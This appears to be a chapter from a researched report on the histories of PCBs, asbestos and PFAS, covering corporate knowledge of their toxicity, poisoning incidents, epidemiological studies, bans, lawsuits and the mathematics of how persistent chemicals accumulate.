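Doctors first saw harm from PCBs in factory workers, who in the 1930s developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease that chlorinated chemicals cause. Three men at the Halowax Corporation in New York died after breathing a mixture of PCBs and related compounds, including chlorinated naphthalenes, which are also toxic. Autopsies showed severe liver damage, but it was unclear from their deaths what PCBs did alone. Halowax asked Cecil Drinker, a Harvard physiologist, to investigate. In 1937 he reported that rats breathing the vapours also suffered liver damage, and he presented the results at a meeting that Monsanto and General Electric attended.

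*From Industrial Toxins to Worldwide Pollutants* (Markowitz, 2018) describes a US government study, published in 1944, that exposed guinea pigs, rabbits and rats to PCBs and found liver damage in every series of experiments. An internal Monsanto document from 1955, quoted in EcoWatch's *Poison Papers*, reads "We know Aroclors are toxic", referring to the company's PCB products. Companies treated the toxicity as a factory hygiene problem, to be solved with ventilation and gloves.

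Nobody had yet looked for PCBs outdoors when Sören Jensen, a chemist in Stockholm, was measuring DDT in wildlife in the mid-1960s. He used a gas chromatograph, which separates the compounds in a sample and records each as a peak. His results kept showing unexplained peaks. He found the same peaks in eagle feathers that a museum had kept since 1942, before DDT was in general use, which ruled out DDT as their source. In 1966 he identified the compounds as PCBs, which he had also found in his own hair and that of his wife and baby daughter.

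By then PCBs had been on the market for more than three decades. Anyone judging them on their record in 1965 would have found sick factory workers but no sign of wider harm, because the instruments that could detect PCBs in wildlife were new and the chemists using them were looking for other chemicals. Some earlier measurements of DDT had probably included PCBs by mistake. Sweden moved quickly after the discovery and had banned the use, manufacture and import of PCBs by 1972, according to *Revisiting old lessons from classic literature on persistent global pollutants*.

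### What Monsanto wrote in 1969 and 1970

Lawsuits later forced Monsanto to hand over its internal papers. They show that the company understood the problem fairly well within three years of Jensen's discovery and was mostly concerned with how much of the business it could keep.

In September 1969 Monsanto set up a committee on Aroclors. The committee's first objective was to "permit continued sales and profits" (*Minutes of Aroclor "Ad Hoc" Committee*, 1969). The following month Farrar, Hodges and colleagues saw little chance of stopping Aroclors 1254 and 1260 from being identified as "nearly global environmental contaminants" (*Report of Aroclor "Ad Hoc" Committee*, 1969). They expected the two products to contaminate human food, especially fish, and thought several species of fish-eating birds might die out.

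The committee had evidence that sediment miles downstream of the company's plants contained up to 2 percent Aroclor. Government scientists had reported that five parts per billion of Aroclor 1254 killed young shrimp in 18 days. Monsanto's plant in Pensacola, Florida, had been losing one to three gallons of it a day. Inspectors had found PCBs in milk from six dairy herds, and all five dishwasher detergents tested also contained them.

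Monsanto had written in March to its 31 largest transformer and capacitor customers. The committee now wanted to tell every buyer of the two worst products, and warned that silence could make the company "derelict, morally if not legally". It also recommended minimizing PCB losses from the plants. Both steps would have reduced pollution, though the report's stated purpose was to prolong sales.

In November, staff presented senior managers with four options. Staff rejected doing nothing, partly because it was the quickest way to be forced out of business. They rejected leaving the business, which earned $10 million a year in gross profit, because there was "selfishly too much Monsanto profit to go out". They also rejected immediately dropping only the two worst products. Instead they proposed a separate plan for each market, with warnings, cleaner plants and substitutes. They estimated a 70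 percent chance of keeping or converting $20.3 million of the $22 million in annual sales if the trouble stayed limited to those two products. The senior managers chose to plan a phase-out of 1254 and 1260. A follow-up presentation in 1970 included the line "the pollution hysteria continues to grow".

The most quoted lines need careful reading. Robin (2010), in *The World According to Monsanto*, quotes "We can't afford to lose one dollar of business" from a company letter of February 1970, but the line is an extract from a longer document. PR Watch, relaying the *Guardian*, reports that a committee listed "create a smokescreen" among its choices. The list also included stopping production and admitting the evidence, so it shows what the committee considered but not what it chose.

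In 1969 Monsanto also hired Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) to test the safety of PCBs by feeding them to animals for two years. When one study came out worse than the company had hoped, Monsanto arranged for the laboratory to repeat some of the work "in order to arrive at better conclusions", according to the historian David Rosner, quoted in Medical Xpress (2023). He says the reports on three Aroclors looked rigorous but came from tests run under compromised conditions. Rosner and Markowitz have studied the papers as experts for people suing Monsanto, which may have affected their selection of documents. Still, a court convicted three IBT managers of fraud in 1983 over tests of other products.

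According to EWG's *Anniston, Alabama*, Monsanto's defence is that it did not know until the late 1960s that PCBs were harmful to people or persistent in the environment, and that it then acted quickly. EWG, a campaign group, disputes this. The claim about persistence is plausible, since Jensen's finding came as a surprise, but the animal studies of 1937 and 1944 make the claim about harm much weaker. American production peaked at about 42,500 tons in 1970, the year after the committee's report.

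Monsanto limited its sales to sealed electrical uses in the early 1970s and stopped making PCBs in 1977. A federal ban on manufacture took effect in 1979. Factories in eastern Europe continued longer, and the last known production ended in the early 1990s.

### Two poisonings through cooking oil

The first large group of people outside factories to fall ill from PCBs had eaten them in rice bran oil. In 1968 a factory in western Japan was heating the oil to remove its smell, and PCB fluid leaked into it from the heating pipes. Hundreds of thousands of chickens had died that winter after eating feed made with a by-product from the same factory. People then developed severe acne, darkened skin and gums, numbness and headaches, an illness they called Yusho, or "oil disease". Counts of victims range from 1,800 to more than 2,000.

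Taiwan had a very similar accident in 1979, known as Yu-Cheng. *Exposure to a Mixture of Polychlorinated Biphenyls and Polychlorinated Dibenzofurans* reports 2,061 registered victims. Investigators took six months to detect PCBs in the oil. Twenty years later, victims still had far more PCBs in their blood than other Taiwanese people.

Some children whose mothers had eaten the oil were born small, with dark skin and deformed nails. In 1988 researchers reported in *Science* that Taiwanese children exposed in the womb had slower mental and physical development than unexposed children. *New Thinking on Neurodevelopment* traces later research on PCBs and the brain to these findings. At ages four to seven the exposed children scored about five points lower on IQ tests. Children born up to six years after the poisoning did as badly as those born soon after it, because their mothers still carried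 the chemicals.

The accidents revealed these effects because doctors knew who had been poisoned, roughly when, and by what. The victims had a visible rash, and their neighbours served as a comparison group. Background exposure is harder to study because everyone carries some PCBs, nobody has a rash, and a child whose IQ is three points lower than it would have been looks like any other child. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a study needs about 140 children in each group to detect a five-point difference reliably, and nearly 900 to detect a two-point difference.

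The poisonings that did most to turn the public against PCBs are a less certain guide to PCBs themselves. They were mainly poisonings by polychlorinated dibenzofurans (furans), much more toxic compounds that formed when some of the fluid was heated. Scientists compare such compounds by weighting each one by its strength relative to the most toxic dioxin. By that measure, furans accounted for 77 percent of the toxicity in Yusho, according to *Aryl Hydrocarbon Receptor and Dioxin-Related Health Hazards*. In the Taiwanese oil, furans and dioxins supplied about sixty times as much toxicity as the few PCBs that chemists had measured, based on figures in *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins*, a European Food Safety Authority review. The measure covers only dioxin-like effects, so PCBs might still harm the developing brain in another way.

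### Lake Michigan children

To study ordinary exposure, researchers needed people who had not eaten poisoned oil. In the early 1980s the psychologists Joseph and Sandra Jacobson began following children in Michigan, many of whose mothers had eaten a lot of fish from Lake Michigan. They estimated each child's exposure before birth from PCBs in the umbilical cord blood and the mother's blood and milk. In 1996 they reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 212 of the children at age 11. After adjustment for differences between families, the most heavily exposed children scored about six IQ points lower than the rest. They were also twice as likely to be at least two years behind in reading comprehension.

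Critics objected to how exposure was measured. Early 1980s methods could not detect PCBs in most of the cord blood samples, so the Jacobsons combined several measures. Lake Michigan fish also contained mercury and DDE, and families who eat a lot of sport fish may differ from other families in ways that statistical adjustment misses. The largest drop was in a small group of children.

Later research is divided. A study of children in Oswego, New York, linked exposure to PCBs before birth to lower IQ, and German researchers reported lower test scores in young children exposed at ordinary European levels. A group in North Carolina found no lasting effect on test scores, and a 2005 analysis of almost 900 American children born around 1960, when industry was still selling PCBs freely, also found none. The evidence favours a small effect but does not support a precise figure.

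A small effect could still matter. If a whole population lost three IQ points, the share scoring below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, would rise from about 2.3 to 3.6 percent. Doctors could not tell which children the chemicals had affected.

### Killer whales

Killer whales are among the most contaminated animals on earth. They live for decades at the top of long food chains and store PCBs in their blubber, and a mother passes much of her load to her calf in milk. In 2018 Jean-Pierre Desforges of Aarhus University and colleagues published a model in *Science* that predicted how PCBs would affect killer whale numbers. They used measurements from more than 350 whales to simulate each population over the next century, with PCBs reducing calf survival and resistance to disease. In the simulations, PCBs threatened the long-term survival of more than half of the populations.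 Populations near industrial coasts, including those of Japan, Brazil and Britain, were the worst affected, and several nearly disappeared. Most populations near the poles did well because they eat less contaminated prey.

The forecast depends on large assumptions. Nobody can feed measured doses of PCBs to killer whales, so the researchers based the effect on calves largely on experiments with mink, which are unusually sensitive to PCBs. They also assumed that exposure would stay the same for a hundred years. UNITAR (2024), a UN training institute, reports that PCB levels have fallen significantly over the past three decades where measurements exist, though they may still be of concern in whales and polar bears. If the decline continues, the model is too pessimistic. The model also leaves out food shortages and noise, which could make the real outlook worse.

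One group off western Scotland and Ireland fits the forecast. Observers have recorded no calves in it since they began following it in the 1990s. A female from the group, known as Lulu, died in 2016 after becoming tangled in fishing rope. Scientists found one of the highest PCB concentrations ever measured in a whale and signs that she had never reproduced. But the group is so small that age or inbreeding might also explain the lack of calves.

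### What remains and who is paying

Estimates of world PCB production range from about 1.0 to 1.5 million tonnes, partly because some factories kept poor records. The United States made about 600,000 tonnes. Weber (2025), in *Action Plan Options and Considerations for Polychlorinated Biphenyls (PCBs) and Polychlorinated Naphthalenes*, attributes 65 percent of the total to Monsanto and the German company Bayer.

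Under the Stockholm Convention, member governments were to make "determined efforts" to take equipment containing PCBs out of use by 2025, starting with the most contaminated, and to dispose of the waste safely by 2028. The phrase "determined efforts" makes it hard to say that a country has broken the rule. A review by the Stockholm Convention (2023) found that the treaty still lacked procedures for dealing with governments that failed to comply, and governments agreed on some that year. IPEN (2025), a network of campaign groups, expected only about 30 percent of members to meet the 2025 deadline.

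The newest official count, in the Stockholm Convention's *Progress towards PCB Elimination*, dates from 2020. Countries had listed 639,057 tonnes in their inventories and had destroyed or exported 581,240 tonnes of PCB waste. The inventory figure is probably too low because many poorer countries have not finished their inventories, and it is far below independent estimates. *Long-banned toxic chemicals remain a global threat* describes a 2022 study that put the total mass of contaminated material at 17 million tonnes, with more than 10 million still to deal with. This total is much larger than the amount of PCBs ever made because technicians refilled old transformers with mineral oil, which the PCB residue then contaminated. In *Environmentally sound management of remaining PCBs in line with the Stockholm Convention*, Harte (2025), a treaty official, listed an updated global report as still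 under development in December.

Old PCBs are still reaching people. When scrap dealers send drained transformers to smelters, the residue settles on nearby soil, where chickens pick it up. Weber cites a study of eggs from around metal plants in seven countries. All 21 pooled samples exceeded the European limit for dioxin-like compounds, and commercial PCBs were the main cause at most of the sites. *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food* reports that people in some places recycle PCB oil into skin cream and pomade, and estimates that destroying the remaining equipment and oil would cost $14 billion to $70 billion.

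Lawsuits in the United States have made Monsanto pay for some of the damage. In 2003 Monsanto and a company it had spun off agreed to pay about $700 million to settle claims from residents of Anniston, where Monsanto had made PCBs for four decades. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and inherited the lawsuits. Teachers, parents and pupils at the Sky Valley Education Center in Washington state claimed that PCBs leaking from old light fittings had made them ill, and in 2021 a jury awarded three teachers $185 million. Early in 2026 Monsanto settled the last eight judgments from the school on confidential terms, according to Chemical Processing's *Bayer's $7.25B Class Action Settlement Resolves Monsanto Glyphosate Cases*.

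States have sued over polluted rivers and lakes. Dorsey (2026), in *Mich. Secures $108M Monsanto PCB Pollution Settlement*, reported in May that Michigan would receive at least $108 million and possibly up to $240 million from Monsanto. Rhode Island could receive up to $62 million. Capriel (2026), in *Monsanto To Pay Mich., RI Up To $302M Over PCB Pollution*, explained that most of the money for the two states depends on what Monsanto recovers in separate lawsuits.

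## Asbestos: a known danger that stayed in use for a century

Asbestos made people ill in the factories that handled it, so asbestos companies could not plausibly claim to be surprised by the harm, as Monsanto could about the worldwide spread of PCBs. A British factory inspector reported the danger in 1898, and Britain banned asbestos a century later.

Asbestos is the commercial name for six silicate minerals that split into fine, strong fibres and withstand fire. Industry mostly used chrysotile, or white asbestos. The other main types were amosite (brown) and crocidolite (blue). Chrysotile mining began at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products, according to *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's history for the European Environment Agency. Some of the benefits were large. Theatre fires killed more than 2,200 people in the 1870s and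 1880s, and a writer in 1919 claimed that asbestos insulation could have saved 95 percent of them. Asbestos also cut heat loss from boilers and made better brake linings.

### How the fibres cause disease

An asbestos fibre just thick enough to see is a bundle of about two million finer ones. Cutting, drilling or wear can release these, and the finest can travel deep into the lungs. Scavenger cells there normally swallow dust and carry it away, but a long fibre does not fit inside a cell. The cell dies and leaks corrosive chemicals into the tissue, and the fibre stays behind for the next cell to attack. Some fibres last for decades.

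This repeated injury scars the lungs, a disease called asbestosis. Scarred lungs are stiff and pass less oxygen to the blood, so patients become breathless. Asbestosis usually takes ten or more years of exposure to develop. The same inflammation damages DNA and makes cells divide more often, which can lead to lung cancer. In later studies of asbestos workers, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by more than 50.

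Some fibres reach the membranes that line the chest and abdomen, where they can cause a cancer called mesothelioma. The disease is very rare in people who have not breathed asbestos. A few months of exposure can be enough to cause it, and it often kills within a year of the first symptoms.

Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after a person first breathes asbestos dust, and mesothelioma after about 40, though individual cases range from roughly 20 to 50. A cell probably has to collect several genetic faults before it grows out of control, and that takes time.

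### British imports and British deaths

The delay is easiest to trace in mesothelioma, because smoking does not cause it. The death figures in this table come from the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) and *Mesothelioma mortality statistics by geographical area for Great Britain, 2026* (2026). The import figures are approximate.

| Period | Asbestos imports | Mesothelioma deaths a year (average) |
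|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | About 150,000 tonnes a year | About 250 |
| 1981–1994 | Falling, to about 15,000 tonnes by 1990 | 821 |
| 1995–2004 | Very low, then banned in 1999 | 1,638 |
| 2005–2014 | Banned | 2,318 |
| 2015–2024 | Banned | 2,411 |

In the early 1970s Britain was importing about 600 tonnes of asbestos for each person who died of mesothelioma. Anyone who compared deaths and use in the same year would have thought the harm small. Forty years later, imports had stopped and annual deaths had risen tenfold. Deaths have now begun to fall, to 2,146 in 2024. Men born between 1935 and 1939 have had among the highest death rates at any given age, because they were young when asbestos use peaked.

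The delay also made the deaths predictable. In 1995 the epidemiologist Julian Peto and colleagues compared successive generations of British men and forecast that male deaths would peak at 2,700 to 3,300 a year around 2020. Male deaths averaged 2,091 a year from 2011 to 2020, so the forecast was roughly right about the timing but at least a quarter too high. By 1995 it was too late to prevent most of the forecast deaths.

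### The warnings, 1898 to 1964

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades with an "easily demonstrated danger to the health of workers". A government medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Deane wrote that a manager might miss the harm because every unhealthy trade has a few old hands who seem to thrive on it, and only a comparison of death rates would show what had happened to the rest. Officials did not make that comparison. Gee, who visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, found workers still pointing to the healthy retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party.

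In 1899 Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people who were in his workroom when he started. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took more care over dust, so the disease was less likely. Nobody checked the claim about the other nine, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers.

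Britain's first systematic study came after doctors had described several deaths in the 1920s, beginning with that of Nellie Kershaw, a textile worker in Rochdale. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, an expert on dust control, examined 363 asbestos workers and reported in 1930 that a quarter had asbestosis. None of those with less than four years' service had it, compared with 66 percent of those with twenty years or more, which is strong evidence that the dust was the cause. The true rate was probably higher, because the study included only people still well enough to work. The government responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust.

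Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers appeared in Britain, Germany and the United States in the 1930s, and Germany made asbestos-related lung cancer a compensable industrial disease in 1943. Turner Brothers, which owned the Rochdale factory, had its own doctor look for an excess of lung cancer. He found none, but admitted he knew no statistics. In 1953 the company asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to investigate. Doll took 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in dusty parts of the factory and compared their causes of death with national rates. Eleven had died of lung cancer, when he would have expected fewer than one. The group was small, but chance could hardly explain the difference. Turner's directors tried to stop him from publishing, but he did so in 1955. The British government took another thirty years to compensate asbestos workers for lung cancer, and then only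 if they also had asbestosis.

The evidence on mesothelioma came from the mining districts of South Africa. A local doctor, Sleggs, noticed an unusual number of these tumours and sent samples to Wagner, a pathologist. They toured the area, asking families and workmates how each patient might have been exposed to asbestos. In 1960 they reported exposure in all but two of 47 cases, including people who had played on waste dumps as children. They had no comparison group, and relatives' memories can be unreliable. But mesothelioma is so rare that 47 cases near a few mines needed some local explanation.

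The New York physician Irving Selikoff found asbestos disease in 15 of 17 patients from one factory. The company refused him its records, so he turned to the insulation workers' union. He traced 632 men who had been members at the end of 1942 and found that 45 had died from cancer of the lung or its lining by 1962, compared with the six to seven deaths expected from national rates. He also examined 392 members with at least twenty years in the trade and found asbestosis in 339. Britain's rules covered factories, but these men worked with asbestos products on building sites. Selikoff presented his results at a conference in New York in 1964, where Molly Newhouse described 76 mesothelioma patients from a London hospital. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

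After 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. At a conference that year, however, researchers who had followed the Rochdale workers suggested that dust control might have completely eliminated the special risks there. They could not have known this, because too few people had worked under the improved conditions for the twenty years that lung cancer takes to appear. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". By the time researchers can measure the harm from one level of dust, factories have moved to a lower one, and managers can again say that the bad results belong to the past, which was Murray's mistake in 1906.

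### What the manufacturers kept to themselves

Some companies knew more than they published. In 1935 the editor of a trade magazine called *Asbestos* wanted to print an article about asbestosis. Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, then the industry's largest firm. Simpson told him that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible. The letters became public in the 1970s through lawsuits by sick workers.

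A group of manufacturers also paid the Saranac Laboratory in New York State to test asbestos dust on animals, on condition that they could approve the results before publication. In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, told them that 8 of 11 mice that had breathed long fibres had developed lung tumours. This was weak evidence of a danger to people. Gardner thought the strain of mice might be unusually prone to tumours, and he wanted to repeat the experiment properly before publishing. He died in 1946 without doing so, and the sponsors had the cancer results removed from the 1951 report. According to Gee and Greenberg, the industry held two unpublished American reports of excess cancers in mice by the end of the 1940s. If Gardner's results had appeared in 1943, other laboratories could have repeated the work twelve years before Doll published.

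### British dust rules and the European ban

Britain's 1931 rules required manufacturers to control dust in parts of the production process and to arrange medical checks and compensation. The rules did not cover builders, shipyard workers and insulation fitters, though their work was often dustier. Inspectors enforced the rules weakly, with only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. In 1969 Britain replaced them with a limit of two million fibres per cubic metre of air, which took no account of cancer. Peto later calculated that about one worker in ten would develop asbestosis at that level.

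Low prices also kept asbestos in use. American oil refineries were insulating with mineral wool in the 1940s and 1950s, but asbestos cost less because its price left out the cost of the illness it caused. Industry cartels also held back substitutes. In 1967 the *Lancet*, a medical journal, called it "ludicrous" to outlaw asbestos in all circumstances and suggested that it could save more lives than it endangered.

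Public opinion moved after television programmes about the victims. A 1982 documentary followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked for a few months in a Yorkshire asbestos factory. The government tightened the limits and licensed the contractors who removed asbestos. Britain banned all forms in 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to do the same. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims if it had acted in 1965, when most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, instead of in 1993.

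### The American ban that a court struck down

In 1989 the EPA ordered an end to almost all asbestos products in the United States, in stages up to 1997. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, at the time required the agency to choose the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately. The judges found that the EPA had not properly considered measures short of a ban. They also objected to the cost, which for some products came to tens of millions of dollars per life saved. The EPA had estimated that the ban would save about 200 lives over 13 years. It had not quantified the benefits after that, and the judges would not let it use them to justify the cost.

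Lawsuits did more than regulators to end American use. Gelman (2026) writes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the same court had upheld an insulation worker's claim in 1973, and that his case opened the modern era of asbestos litigation. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of such claims, although it was still profitable. American asbestos consumption fell from 803,000 tons in 1973 to 500 tons or less in every year since 2018.

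Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and the EPA tried again. Its new rule (EPA, 2024) bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, mostly brake parts, gaskets and the diaphragms some factories use to make chlorine. Eight plants still used the diaphragms when the agency wrote the rule, although two thirds of American chlorine is made without asbestos, according to EPA figures. The last of the plants has until 2036 to switch. Under the Trump administration, the agency considered rewriting the rule but told the court in July 2025 that it would not (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025).

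The rule survived its court challenge on 19 November 2026, in the court that had struck down the 1989 ban. Chemical industry associations had argued that it went too far, while unions and health groups had argued that it did not go far enough. Writing for three judges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Engelhardt (2026) dismissed every petition because none of the challengers had proved that the rule injured its members. The ban therefore remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether the EPA had acted lawfully. Two months earlier, another three-judge panel of the same court, including one judge from the asbestos case, had thrown out a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. That decision could disrupt American chemical regulation as much as the 1991 ruling did, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*.

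### Who still uses asbestos, and how many people die

In the US Geological Survey (USGS) annual summary *Asbestos*, Flanagan (2026) puts world mine production at 960,000 tons in 2025, less than half of world consumption in 2000. Russia leads with 310,000 tons, followed by China and Kazakhstan with about 250,000 each and Brazil with 150,000. The fall since 2023 may not be real. A year earlier, the USGS (2025) put Russian output at 600,000 tons. In *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain*, the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen (2026) quotes an unnamed source who called the low total "a bit of a mirage" and said newer data show Russia producing at typical levels. If Russia's output is still 600,000 tons, the world total is about 1.25 million.

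Most of the asbestos goes into cement roofing and pipes in Asia, and India is the largest importer. In China, the number of companies working with asbestos was still growing in 2019, according to *Disease burden of asbestos-related diseases in China (1990–2023) based on GBD estimates*. Brazil's supreme court has ruled mining and use unconstitutional, but one mine still exports. A 2024 state law gives that mine five years to close, but the five years start only when the owner and the state agree on a closure plan, which they had not done by September 2025.

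The latest estimate of deaths comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that attributes deaths in every country to their causes. It estimates that asbestos at work caused about 230,700 cancer deaths worldwide in 2023, as reported in *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023* (Girardi, Brauer and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, deaths would reach ten million in about 43 years. Bostrom and Ćirković suggest that number as a rough threshold for a global catastrophe.

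Researchers reach the figure through a model, since no country can say which of its lung cancers asbestos caused. They start with mesothelioma and work out where each population lies between two extremes:

Asbestos impact ratio = (M − N) / (M* − N)

M is the mesothelioma death rate in the population, N is the rate in people with no exposure, and M* is the rate in heavily exposed workers. Suppose, with invented figures, that N is 2 per million, M* is 102 and a country's M is 12. The ratio (M − N)/(M* − N) is then 0.1, as if one person in ten had done heavy asbestos work. If such work doubled the risk of lung cancer, asbestos would account for about 9 percent of the country's lung cancer deaths. The researchers repeat this for cancers of the larynx and ovary, then add the mesothelioma deaths.

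The method depends on accurate diagnosis of mesothelioma. Where doctors miss cases, the ratio and the estimates for every other cancer are too low. The figure also leaves out deaths from asbestosis, though it may include some deaths from exposure outside work. WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) gives more than 200,000 deaths a year, based on 2016 data, compared with 107,000 in an older WHO publication. The increase probably reflects a change of method more than a change in deaths.

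*Burden and trends of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in China* estimates that workplace exposure to asbestos caused 29,020 cancer deaths in China in 2021, with a range of 18,442 to 42,779. China has used asbestos heavily in recent decades, so deaths there have probably not peaked yet.

### The case for "controlled use"

Producers accept that asbestos has killed people, but argue that modern use of chrysotile need not. They blame past disease mainly on blue and brown asbestos, and on dusty trades such as spraying insulation. They say that chrysotile fibres don't last as long in the lungs and that modern products bind them in cement, so the risk should be small if factories control dust. They add that chrysotile gives poor countries cheap, durable roofs and water pipes. Murray (1990) made a version of this case in *Asbestos*, published in the *British Journal of Industrial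 Medicine*, writing that asbestos still had useful applications if industry controlled it properly.

There is good evidence that some types of asbestos fibre are more dangerous than others. John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton of the Health and Safety Executive estimated in 2000 that, for the same dose, amosite was about 100 times as likely as chrysotile to cause mesothelioma, and crocidolite about 500 times. The difference is smaller for lung cancer. A study published in 2024 and led by IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, followed about 30,000 workers at a chrysotile mine and its mills in the Russian town of Asbest. It found that men's deaths from lung cancer rose with their exposure to dust, but there were only 13 deaths from mesothelioma.

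IARC had concluded by 1986 that all three main types cause cancer and that nobody had established a safe level for any of them. WHO agrees and says the most efficient way to prevent asbestos-related diseases is to stop using asbestos altogether. It objects to controlled use mainly on practical grounds. A cement sheet may be safe in the factory, but builders saw it, storms break it and demolition crews smash it decades later, mostly without masks or dust extraction. The *Chrysotile Asbestos Fact Sheet* from the Australian government's Asbestos and Silica Safety and Eradication Agency calls controlled use unfeasible for similar reasons. Producers also say substitutes may be dangerous. Some synthetic fibres do cause cancer, but WHO points out that many building materials need no fibres.

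Canada challenged France's 1997 asbestos ban at the World Trade Organization, arguing that controlled use was a sufficient alternative. The WTO's appeal body ruled for France in 2001. It found that controlled use had not been shown to work and would still leave workers at significant risk, so France did not have to accept it in place of a ban. It also ruled that governments may rely on qualified scientific opinion even if most scientists disagree. The judges' doubts about control are supported by the history of Britain, a rich country with factory inspectors that barely enforced its 1931 dust rules for nearly forty years. Chrysotile is probably less dangerous than other types of asbestos, as its producers say, but they have not shown that a builder in a country with few inspectors can use it safely.

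### Whether asbestos counts as industrial chemistry

Unlike the other three materials, asbestos comes from mines. It spread around the world mainly through trade, by ship, whereas DDT and PCBs travelled on the wind and up food chains. Its worst harm fell on workers whom researchers could find through payrolls or union lists, which made the cause easier to prove than the effect of PCBs on children's intelligence. According to a study cited by the Health and Safety Executive, nearly half of the mesotheliomas in British men born in the 1940s came from work in the building trades.

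Asbestos also harmed people who did not work with it. In a British study, only about a third of the mesotheliomas in women in the 2000s could be traced to their own work or to living with an asbestos worker. Many of the rest probably came from fibres in schools, offices and homes. People breathed asbestos without choosing to use it, and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain had this in mind when he compared machine learning with asbestos.

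The broadest version of the clean-record argument is that there has been no serious harm worldwide, so it does not matter whether a substance was mined or made in a laboratory. Asbestos is a clearer counterexample than DDT or PCBs, because researchers can estimate its deaths in the hundreds of thousands a year. But anyone who counts asbestos among chemistry's failures also has to count gypsum, limestone, china clay and other minerals mined and sold in bulk among the materials that might have failed.

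## PFAS: thousands of compounds that hardly break down

Industry valued PFAS because they reacted with almost nothing, and for about fifty years most scientists assumed they would be inert in the body too. 3M and DuPont, which made most of the American supply, sold products made with them from the 1940s. Little research on their toxicity had been published by 1990, although DuPont's chief toxicologist had reported enlarged livers in rats in 1961.

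### One bond and its uses

All PFAS contain carbon-fluorine bonds, the strongest single bonds in organic chemistry. Fluorine pulls the electrons it shares with carbon toward itself, which makes the bond short and hard to break. The fluorine atoms also pack tightly around the carbon chain and leave other molecules little room to attack it. Bacteria that digest oil usually start at a carbon-hydrogen bond, and a fully fluorinated chain has none.

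Fluorine holds its electrons so tightly that a fluorinated chain barely attracts other molecules, and both water and grease run off it. PTFE, the plastic that DuPont sold as Teflon, consists of long fluorinated chains. Other PFAS have a short fluorinated tail and a head that dissolves in water, so they gather where water meets other substances. In firefighting foam, they help a thin film of water spread over burning fuel and seal it off. The two most studied PFAS, PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid, which DuPont called C8) and PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonic acid, a 3M product), have this structure and contain eight carbon atoms each. Teflon factories used PFOA to keep particles of new plastic from clumping in water, and released much of it through chimneys and drains.

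Regulators often start from the 2021 definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. With a few exceptions, this definition covers any substance with a carbon atom that has three fluorine atoms attached, or two if the carbon is inside a chain, and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached to that carbon. Chemists can add such a group to almost any molecule, lengthen the chain or change the group at its end, and each variation is a new compound. The class therefore includes refrigerant gases, rubber seals, some pesticides and the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac). An EPA list that Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) cite in *The Devil they Knew* has 12,034 entries. The European Court of Auditors' audit of EU policy, *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), gives a total of about 10,000 and reports that companies make and use more than 1,400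 of them. The OECD's definition is based on structure, so meeting it does not show that a compound is harmful, and nobody has tested most of these compounds.

### The arithmetic of persistence

The earlier example of a substance with a ten-year half-life follows from a short formula. Suppose that E units of a substance enter the environment each year and that a fraction k of the stock breaks down each year. Starting from zero, the stock after t years is:

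S(t) = (E/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

The rate k is 0.693 divided by the half-life in years. The stock cannot exceed E/k, because at that level, as much breaks down each year as factories release. The table shows the result for a release of one unit a year.

| Years of release | Stock if the half-life is 1 year | Stock if the half-life is 100 years | Total released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 9.7 | 10 |
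| 50 | 1.4 | 42 | 50 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 72 | 100 |

The short-lived substance levels off at about 1.4 units within a few years and stays there for as long as the release continues. The long-lived one is still rising after a century, towards a ceiling of 144 units. For the first ten years, it builds up almost as if it did not break down.

Suppose a government halves the release after 50 years. The stock of the short-lived substance halves within a few years, but the stock of the long-lived one keeps growing, from 42 units to about 51 over the next 50 years. Holding it steady would require cutting the release by about 70 percent. Even if the release stops, 93 percent of the long-lived stock remains ten years later. The half-life of PFOS may be even longer. Laboratory tests in water detected no breakdown, so the usual published figure, more than 41 years, is a lower bound.

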